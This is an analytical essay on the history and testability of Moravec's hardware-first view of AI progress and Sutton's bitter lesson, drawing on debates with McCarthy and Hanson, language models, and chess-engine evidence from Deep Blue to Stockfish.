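# Whether deep learning and the bitter lesson vindicated the hardware-first view of AI progress

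## The hardware-first view and the bitter lesson

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for half a century about what holds their field back. Some say they lack the ideas needed to write the programs, and others say their computers are too weak. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, became a leading advocate of the second position between the 1970s and the 1990s. On his hardware-first view, the pace of AI progress depends mainly on the computing power available to researchers.

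In a short 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, made a related claim that he called the bitter lesson. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task.

The hardware-first view and the bitter lesson support each other, but they answer different questions, and a person can hold either one without the other. Enthusiasts for computing power sometimes treat them as a single idea. Samuel Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, links Moravec directly to Sutton and calls the result the "Compute Theory of Everything".

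### Moravec on computing power and the pace of progress

Moravec came to his view as a student at Stanford. According to his short memoir *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he was writing simple programs for stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s, and the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to run them in real time, let alone match a whole nervous system.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, put the gap between the computers of the day and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of about one million, and compared AI to early aviation. Designers with a weak engine have to get the aerodynamics nearly right before leaving the ground, while a strong engine lets them fly a crude aircraft and refine it from experience. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. AI researchers with slow machines were like designers with weak engines, and they spent their effort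 looking for shortcuts that would save computation, with no evidence that such shortcuts existed. Faster machines would let them run rival schemes side by side and see which worked. Even in this early version of the hardware-first view, researchers still have to find good ideas, but more power helps them do so sooner.

Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) also complained that his colleagues had stopped discussing the shortage. He attributed their silence partly to wishful thinking and partly to fear that funders would dismiss AI as impractical.

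The version people now quote came twenty years later, in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). It opened with the claim that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. His first evidence came from thirty years of work in his own field, computer vision. 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line against a mottled background, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated patch of grey, as cruise missile guidance systems did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough sense of the three-dimensional space around it.

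Moravec argued that AI researchers had not received the enormous improvement in computers since the 1950s. This was his answer to sceptics who took AI's slower progress over the same period as evidence that computing power mattered little. By his figures, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The reason was that AI laboratories used progressively cheaper machines. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s to million-dollar machines in the 1970s, hundred-thousand-dollar minicomputers in the early 1980s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the end of that decade. The number of researchers also grew, which spread the machines more thinly. Falling prices therefore put cheaper computers in the hands of more people without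 making individual programs faster.

Moravec called this period the "big freeze". He said it ended around 1990, when AI computers had become so cheap that nobody had reason to buy cheaper ones. From then on, the computing power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Moravec took the timing as support for his claim. He also pointed to computer chess, which had kept improving throughout the freeze. Chess programs had kept their access to the largest machines because computer companies valued the publicity.

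Moravec's best-known image extends the argument to everything people do. He described a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is water that slowly floods this landscape. The order seems backwards to most people, who find walking easy and theorems hard. Moravec argued that human abilities are strong in whatever mattered for survival and weak in things far removed from it, whereas a computer's potential extends evenly over all tasks. A weak computer can therefore overtake people at arithmetic, while matching them at moving and seeing takes a very powerful one. In 1998 he placed the waterline at the foothills and, based on his estimate of the brain's computing power, expected it to cover the peaks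 within another half century.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pressed Moravec on how strict he meant the link between computer power and AI progress to be. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers a gigantic computer overnight, but said that under the circumstances of the time, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". On this view, computer power was the main constraint at that time, but another constraint could replace it.

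### McCarthy's contrary view

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed with him. McCarthy thought existing computers were already good enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He liked to measure the shortage in great physicists. Moravec remembered the figure as two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

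McCarthy (1976) responded to Moravec's 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He argued that better hardware might not be sufficient, because nothing guaranteed that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. Separately, he argued that better hardware might not be necessary, because he thought the computers of the time could do the job if "well enough programmed". Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which try enormous numbers of possibilities without much cleverness, were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this premise simply false, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

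McCarthy had not changed his mind three decades later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Successes of raw computing power did not move him because, he argued, whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers have shown that they do not understand how to do it efficiently. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He compared this to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of using them to study inheritance.

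Moravec thought this approach missed most of what a mind does. In his replies to the 1998 commentary, he accused McCarthy and others of trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and requires vast computing power and vast accumulated knowledge. He considered lack of money the major cause of the big freeze, and McCarthy's attitude, which generations of students absorbed, a minor one.

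In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy said that more of the same would not produce human-level AI. He listed the next thousandfold gain in computer speed and "bigger neural nets" among the things that would not be enough. Both have since become central to the field.

### Neural networks and training compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, usually after a small adjustment, passes the total on to other units. The input numbers might encode a photograph, and the output numbers might encode the word "cat". The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input.

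Training, rather than a programmer, sets the values of the parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which way each parameter should move to shrink the error, and moves all of them a little. It repeats this with many more examples. Whatever the network can do after training lies in its parameters. This approach is called deep learning when the network has many layers of units, each feeding the next.

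All of this is arithmetic, so people can count the operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication or addition. A unit with three inputs performs three multiplications and two additions to form its sum, for a total of five FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas MIPS measures a machine's speed. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second supplies 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

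Moravec's brain comparisons concern the computing power a mind needs while it is running. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) questions this focus, since modern developers often use enormous amounts of compute to train a model that needs little to run. Moravec foresaw this division of labour in 1998, when he described large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would work through the training data and then copy the results into many robots. He did not estimate there how much computation the training would take.

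### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same sequence again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into their systems.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

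Built-in knowledge means facts, features or structure about a task that people put into a system instead of letting the system learn them. Sutton thought researchers had an understandable reason to rely on it. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the results. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes massively cheaper. The built-in knowledge then becomes a burden, because it tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less able to use the extra computing power. Sutton granted that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but he thought they compete in practice because researchers have limited time and grow attached to the approach they have invested in.

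Search and learning appear in the fourth step because they can turn almost any amount of computation into better performance. Search means examining many possibilities and choosing the best. A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so each further step of lookahead multiplies the work about thirtyfold unless the program can skip some branches. A faster machine therefore always has more positions to examine. Learning means that the system adjusts itself in response to data or experience, as a neural network does during training. More computation allows a larger network, more examples, or both.

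Speech recognition shows all four steps. In the 1970s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a competition. Many entrants built in human knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used statistical models with much less of this knowledge and far more computation, and the statistical models won. Deep learning later continued this trend, using even less human knowledge and even more computation.

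Sutton concluded from this history that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down how people think about space, objects or other agents, because he considered the contents of minds endlessly complex. He recommended building in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

Two critics of this kind of conclusion will come up repeatedly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former laboratory director at MIT and co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, which argued that the successful systems had only moved human ingenuity elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that learning systems need innate structure.

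### Where the two theses agree and where they part

Sutton and Moravec name the same ultimate cause, the continuing exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Moravec traced that fall back to the mechanical calculators of 1900 and found that the computation a given amount of money could buy rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980.

Moravec also noticed a small version of Sutton's pattern two decades before Sutton wrote about it. He observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were finely hand-crafted, because nothing else would fit. The first good programs for reading printed text, at around 10 MIPS, used letter-part detectors that people had designed by hand. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned to recognise letters entirely from examples. Sutton complained that researchers worked as though their computing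 power were constant. That habit looks more reasonable if, as Moravec's figures for the big freeze suggest, their computing power was nearly constant for thirty years.

Moravec's claim is about what sets the pace of AI progress, while Sutton's is about which methods win. If hand-written programs had improved in step with hardware and stayed ahead of learned ones, Moravec would be right and Sutton wrong. If learning had displaced hand-written programs everywhere, but in bursts that followed new inventions and had little to do with the computers available, Sutton could still be right about which methods win, but Moravec would be wrong about the pace.

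Neither man says that ideas are unnecessary. Moravec credited forty years of progress in computer chess to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endgames, careful tuning of how programs score positions, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that the machines could explore. The breakthroughs Sutton describes also require somebody to find a good way to use the computation. Search and learning are themselves ideas, though they contain no detail about any particular task.

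Moravec's expectations show how much the two theses can differ. In 1998 he thought that learning would matter more and more, but he told his commentators that arrangements more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for robots. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, reports that he considers AI broadly on the track he predicted but admits one important misjudgement. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs with custom-coded functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data.

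## What evidence would confirm or refute the two claims

Moravec and Sutton both generalised from the history of their field, and people who like a generalisation can usually find a way to defend it against contrary evidence. The bitter lesson is especially easy to defend because Sutton's essay uses the terms "ultimately", "in the long run" and "general".

### How the bitter lesson escapes refutation

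Sutton wrote that general methods "ultimately" win, but he set no date. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, asked whether that meant five years, twenty or a hundred. Without a date, a defender can always reply to a hand-built system's lead by saying that general methods need more time. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess and Go from the rules alone. Nielsen guessed, while admitting he had no evidence, that its approach would have lost badly to the chess computer Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. If he is right, hand-built chess knowledge was the better choice in 1997 and the worse one twenty years later, and Sutton's claim is consistent with both results.

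Sutton described the wait as slightly longer than a typical research project, yet in his own examples Go came twenty years after chess. It would be fairer to him to set the limit in computing power rather than years, since he thinks cheaper computation decides the contest. The choice matters because estimates of how much computing power twenty years will add differ widely. Moravec assumed that the price of computing halves every year, which gives a millionfold gain in twenty years. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with the two founders of a new AI company, Sutton assumed a doubling every eighteen months, which gives only a ten-thousandfold gain over the same period.

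The word "general" is just as open to interpretation, so progress in protein folding can look compatible with the bitter lesson or like an exception to it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that researchers should build specialised systems, and they also say they agree with the lesson. They distinguish knowing about a domain from concentrating on it. With more computing power, they argue, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they attribute its success partly to design choices specific to the task. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, took protein folding as a sign of the lesson's limits, because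 progress there came from combining domain knowledge with machine learning.

People also disagree about what counts as success. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, pointed out that researchers chose chess as a measure because they believed a machine would have to think like a person to play it well. A machine that won by other means did not achieve the goal of those who wanted to understand thinking, which was also McCarthy's complaint. Success is easier to judge in speech recognition and computer vision, because people want the words or objects recognised and can measure exactly that.

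### Three claims that evidence could refute

The bitter lesson's method claim holds that, as computing power grows, methods with less built-in domain knowledge overtake methods with more. The claim would fail for a task if the computing power used for it grew ten-thousandfold, about twenty years' growth by Sutton's estimate, and the method with more built-in knowledge still led on a measure everyone had agreed on beforehand. It would also fail if people regained a lost lead by putting knowledge back in. Researchers can get a first indication sooner by running both methods on the same task with small and large amounts of computing power. If the claim is right, the lead of the method with more built-in knowledge should shrink as computing power increases.

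Moravec's thesis contains two separate claims. The pacing claim is that AI ability in a field grows about as fast as its researchers' computing power. A long period in which computing power grew quickly but ability barely improved would count against it, and so would rapid improvement on unchanged machines. But ability is hard to measure, because nobody knows what it means to be twice as good at reading or walking.

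Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, found the same problem with a hypothesis derived from the bitter lesson, that a model's cognitive ability grows with the compute used to train it. The weak version of this hypothesis holds only that a model's error on unfamiliar examples falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows. A flattening curve would refute it, but they find this version uninteresting because people care about what a model can do, not its error as such. The strong version holds that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. Because unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, no particular result can contradict it.

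Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want forecasters to name the exact abilities in advance. They also warn that the choice of score can create a pattern in the results. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic in language models, where apparent jumps in ability vanished once the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers. Moravec's list of vision tasks, which gives a MIPS figure for each, comes closer to what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for than much of the later writing on scaling.

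According to the sufficiency claim, human-level ability follows soon after affordable hardware matches the brain's computing power. Moravec estimated that this would take 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The claim would be false if such machines had been common for a decade and people could still do much that no machine could.

Defenders of the hardware-first view could dispute Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that would only delay the test of their view. In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg estimated that the cortex has about 10<sup>14</sup> links between groups of neurons, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At Moravec's rate of progress, hardware would improve by a factor of a hundred in less than seven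 years.

Failures on weaker machines cannot refute the sufficiency claim. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, recalled the Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, whose promoters had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, and said that little had come of it. Moravec replied that a person's brain is only 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, while computers had been about a hundred million times less powerful than the brain. If so, the project's failure was to be expected whether or not its ideas were good.

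### Hanson's test: fewer researchers with bigger computers

In the same commentary, Hanson proposed the first sharp test of the pacing claim. Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on the big freeze, and Hanson asked whose computer set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed AI up greatly by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine had been. Hanson believed that before 1990 some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were built from thousands of small processors.

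Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the Connection Machine had been disappointing. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two ordinary workstations could have matched. But he accepted the arithmetic behind Hanson's proposal to give the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1%. Each remaining site would have had a hundred times the computing power, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. He added that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still help by Moravec's logic, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the people gives each person ten times as much.

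Moravec then wrote down a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The workstation has to improve a millionfold, which takes about twenty doublings. A researcher with *k* workstations' worth of hardware starts log<sub>2</sub> *k* doublings ahead, so the wait in years is roughly

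20 − log<sub>2</sub> *k*

Moravec worked out four cases. The last column below multiplies his researchers by his years.

| Researchers | Computing power each in year 1 | Hardware sufficient in | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | year 14 | 140 |

Cutting the number of researchers from 1,000 to ten brings the date forward by six years and removes more than 99% of the work. Moravec did not believe ten people would be enough. He thought AI was repeating the evolution of natural intelligence, which had taken at most about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments. Engineers were repeating it about ten million times faster, but only because hundreds of thousands of them made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. He wrote that many of those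 contributions depended on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

This answer stated something the model left out. The dates in the table are the years when the hardware becomes sufficient, and Moravec assumed that researchers would have made all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson said the model still needed the number of trials, their cost, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. A production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the computers and the people, would be even better. Without one, the model could not identify the best plan. Hanson noted that if adding workers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

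Neither man wrote down such a function, but a simple one shows what they disagreed about. Suppose the rate of successful trials is proportional to *c<sup>a</sup>n<sup>b</sup>*, where *c* is the computing power per researcher and *n* is the number of researchers. With a fixed stock of hardware *H*, each researcher gets *H*/*n*, and the rate becomes proportional to *H<sup>a</sup>n<sup>b−a</sup>*. Firing people then speeds up progress only if *a* is larger than *b*. Moravec's remark about lottery tickets implies that *b* is larger.

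He could believe that and still call computer power the pacing factor, because computing power was growing much faster than the number of researchers. If, purely for illustration, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, twenty years of annual doubling in computing power per researcher would raise the rate of successful trials a thousandfold, while ten times as many researchers would raise it about sixfold. On this reading, Hanson's thought experiment shows that the pacing claim is incomplete but does not refute it, since nobody can work out how much a laboratory should gain from extra machines without knowing *a*. Moravec guessed that if "Microsoft or someone else" greatly increased its researchers' computing power, the work would speed up somewhat, but less than proportionally.

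Moravec did not expect anyone to spend much on computers for AI. When David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody should put twenty million dollars into a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it. Spending more increased computing power only linearly, while waiting increased it exponentially. AI companies have since spent billions, so researchers' computing power can now grow much faster than its price falls. A test of the pacing claim therefore has to track the machines researchers actually used.

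### Are language models a case of the bitter lesson?

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because these looked limited by computing power. They had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, and blamed slow progress on the number of facts a program would need. Hanson argued that there was no particular reason to expect ability in those fields to follow computing power. When Moravec answered that intelligence needs both, including terabytes of knowledge, Hanson asked whether the pacing claim covered gathering those terabytes. Moravec did not answer directly.

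Language was long the obvious example of a knowledge-limited field. Sutton calls it a holdout of symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules. Language models were then trained on terabytes of data from the internet, and many people thought their success vindicated Sutton. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, found Sutton's essay through two articles that presented the language models GPT-4 and Grok 3 as further proof of it. Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, lists language processing along with AlphaZero as evidence that Sutton was right.

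Sutton himself is not sure whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it "an interesting question". He said they clearly use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Language models would then be superseded, as hand-written chess knowledge was in his essay. But later in the interview he said that the general methods of search and learning had "totally won", and he counted the surprising success of language models as one of the gratifying signs of this.

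Sutton made the case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, his former student and a leading figure behind AlphaZero. They call language models "human-centric AI" and argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond them. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. As an example of learning from experience, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

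AlphaProof began with human proofs and went well, which fits Patel's position at least as well as Sutton's. Patel had suggested that developers could begin with human knowledge and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that this was possible in every past case of the bitter lesson but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become locked into the human-knowledge approach.

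By 2026 Sutton had a divided view of language models, which he described in the Sequoia Capital interview as "both a positive example and a negative example". They are a positive example because the internet allowed developers to scale up enormously, and a negative one because the internet's finite size eventually holds the models back. He rejected synthetic data, meaning training examples that developers generate by computer, as "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed explained why by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation. That question could serve as a test for sorting systems. Language models fail it, but AlphaZero passes because it makes its own training data by playing against itself.

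Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, because their company, Oak Lab, is developing systems that learn from experience. The Next Web, in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*, notes that Sequoia, the venture firm that hosted them, also backs Silver's new laboratory. The article contrasts their view with that of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thinks of language models as ghosts distilled from human writing and considers improving them a legitimate path.

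No outcome for language models can refute the bitter lesson as long as Sutton and his readers classify the models differently. If the models keep improving, his readers can credit computation. If the models stall and something else replaces them, Sutton can say that relying on human knowledge has failed again. To make the claim testable, people have to decide what counts as human knowledge before they see the result.

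In the slides *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) finds the bitter lesson ambiguous about whose knowledge it means. Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build in, and it leaves open how to count the knowledge of the millions of people who wrote the training text. In the accompanying ICLR Blogposts essay, Rogers argues that scaling has made the field more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. Developers even select training data to do well on particular tests, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing rules by hand. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees a large-scale return to the expert systems era, when specialists helped turn their own thinking into code. Developers now spend billions of dollars on specialists who write example answers instead.

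In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask defends using human data because it saves computation. Trask argues that evolution and human culture have already done an extraordinary amount of computing, which a system that starts from nothing has to repeat. Even if that is right, such a system might still do better eventually.

It is best to test two versions of the method claim. The narrow version counts only the human knowledge that designers build in themselves. Language models contain little of that compared with the hand-written language programs before them, so their success supports the narrow version. The wide version also counts knowledge that a system learns from human examples. By that count, language models contain more human knowledge than the earlier programs, so confirming the wide version would require a system with much less of it to beat them at the same tasks.

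Recent history does not favour the wide version so far. Silver and Sutton recount how the field largely dropped learning from experience, which had mastered board and video games, in favour of more general-purpose systems trained on human data. Computing power grew throughout those years, yet researchers moved towards using more human knowledge. This is not a clean refutation, because the older systems never competed with language models at language. According to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton said in July 2026 that he was somewhat disappointed with the past eight years, and predicted that within eight more the field would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. This forecast has a date, 2034, which the word "ultimately" does not provide. But it concerns what researchers will believe, and they could accept an approach before it wins, or even if it never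 does.

### Advice to researchers

Much of Sutton's essay reads as advice, including its call to stop writing down how people think. In his short version for Sequoia Capital in 2026, he says not to let human knowledge distract you and to work on learning methods that scale with computation. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he gave much the same advice in a talk in Shanghai that July. Patel, in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, also takes the lesson to be about which techniques researchers should look for. If the lesson is advice, asking for a refutation is a mistake, since advice can be good or bad but not false.

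This advice is good only if the prediction behind it comes true soon enough to matter to the person taking it. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A company that needs a working product in two years, or a doctoral student with three years of funding, should therefore ignore him unless the general method will win within that time. If Nielsen's guess about 1997 is right, a chess team that followed the advice then would have lost. Supporting the advice therefore requires evidence about timing as well as evidence for the method claim.

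Sutton has also described the lesson more modestly, telling Patel that it was an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next seventy years. Historians can check such an observation, but it gives no reason to expect that language models will be surpassed. Sutton does expect this, so in practice he treats the lesson as more than a summary of the past.

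### The choice of examples

If the bitter lesson is a summary of the past, whether it holds depends largely on which parts of the past it covers. Sutton's essay counts chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as wins for computation. Nielsen objects that it leaves out much of what computers do. Nobody produces operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning. Human understanding has produced better algorithms for factoring large numbers, and Nielsen judges that these have contributed far more than faster chips. Deep learning is nearly hopeless for some physics simulations until researchers build in the symmetries of the problem.

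Sutton's defenders could say that operating systems and factoring are not AI. Nielsen anticipated this reply and thought it avoided the problem by reserving the name "AI" for problems that hand-written methods handle badly. Rezende's comment suggests a better answer: the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This fits Sutton's own reason for the lesson, that the world and minds are endlessly complex. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a cat, the way people can define factoring a number. This restriction makes the lesson less general, but it lets people say in advance which tasks the method claim covers.

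Later developments answer the objection more directly and are better evidence than anything in the original essays, because Sutton published in March 2019 and Moravec in 1998, and neither could pick his examples from what came afterwards. Even so, breakthroughs still attract more attention than failures. Sutton chose chess and Go knowing how they had turned out, so we should expect them to fit the method claim. If they fit it badly, that would be a serious problem for the claim.

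## Chess and Go: from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Board games are a convenient place to start testing the pacing claim and the method claim, because playing strength has a number. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Programs can also play thousands of games against older or slower versions of themselves, so researchers can change the hardware and the software separately.

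### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by tree search. It followed lines of moves and replies to a limited depth, and a scoring function gave a number to the position at the end of each line. The search then worked backwards on the assumption that Deep Blue would pick the highest number at each of its turns and Kasparov the lowest at his. Deep Blue played the move with the best guaranteed score.

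Most of these lines cannot affect the choice of move, and a method called alpha-beta search skips them. Suppose the machine has found one move that leaves it no worse than level. It then considers a second move and finds that Kasparov could win its queen in reply. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because Kasparov could always choose that one.

The chess knowledge was mainly in the scoring function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the standard design, which Deep Blue largely shared. Experts devise features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the score is a weighted sum of those features. The program follows captures and checks before scoring a position, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens can make one side look lost when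 it is not.

Deep Blue scored about 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. In the final design, the team not only increased speed but also tried to put every scoring term from the chess books onto the chip.

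Sutton counts the 1997 match as a victory for "massive, deep search" over methods that relied on human understanding of chess. It is a mild example of the method claim, because Deep Blue still contained a great deal of chess knowledge, though less than programs meant to reason like a grandmaster. Sutton also notes that learning played no big role in it.

Moravec also used the match to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. He judged that Deep Blue's chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, although the machine's general-purpose speed was only about 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to a problem as strange as chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case his estimate implied a close match. This argument assumes that playing at Kasparov's level takes roughly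 the same computing power whatever program is used.

### Hardware and software in chess

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured computing power in positions searched per second. On average, Elo ratings rose by about 38 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year. In their regression, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's builders had assumed a similar gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed when they planned their hardware.

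This seems to support the pacing claim well, as long as "rate" means that strength rises by equal steps as computing power multiplies. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise describes fairly regular progress since the first chess program of 1951. By the rating lists that AI Impacts uses, machines overtook people only in 2006, years after Deep Blue's win, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851.

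But software improved over the same decades, and a regression cannot easily separate two things that rose together, so 88% is not hardware's share of the credit. Even the measure of computing power mixes hardware with software, because faster code also raises the number of positions per second. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness" computing power. They defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' own experiments and to the money people spent on bigger machines, but add that this defence is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

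In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) held the software fixed and limited how many positions it could search in a game. The software was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess engines. It played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines, which anchored the ratings. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert the search limits into MIPS, with an error of perhaps 20% and certainly less than 50%. Stockfish 8 stayed at Kasparov's level down to 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994. With better software, a PC could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's Deep Blue did.

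This result weakens Moravec's argument from Deep Blue. The 486 had about 1/44,000 of the computing power he credited to Deep Blue. To keep his estimate of the brain's computing power, he would have to say that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of less than one in a million. That might be true, but there is no independent reason to prefer that figure to 1/30, and since his argument fits both equally well, it is not evidence about the brain.

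The experiment better supports McCarthy, who maintained that existing computers were fast enough if people programmed them well enough. For chess in 1994 he was right. Moravec could answer that nobody wrote the program until two decades later, and that its developers had much faster machines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, raises this as a problem for any such experiment. Developers obtain some of an engine's knowledge by having large computers play or analyse far more games than was feasible in the old engine's day, so some of what looks like better software is the stored result of computation.

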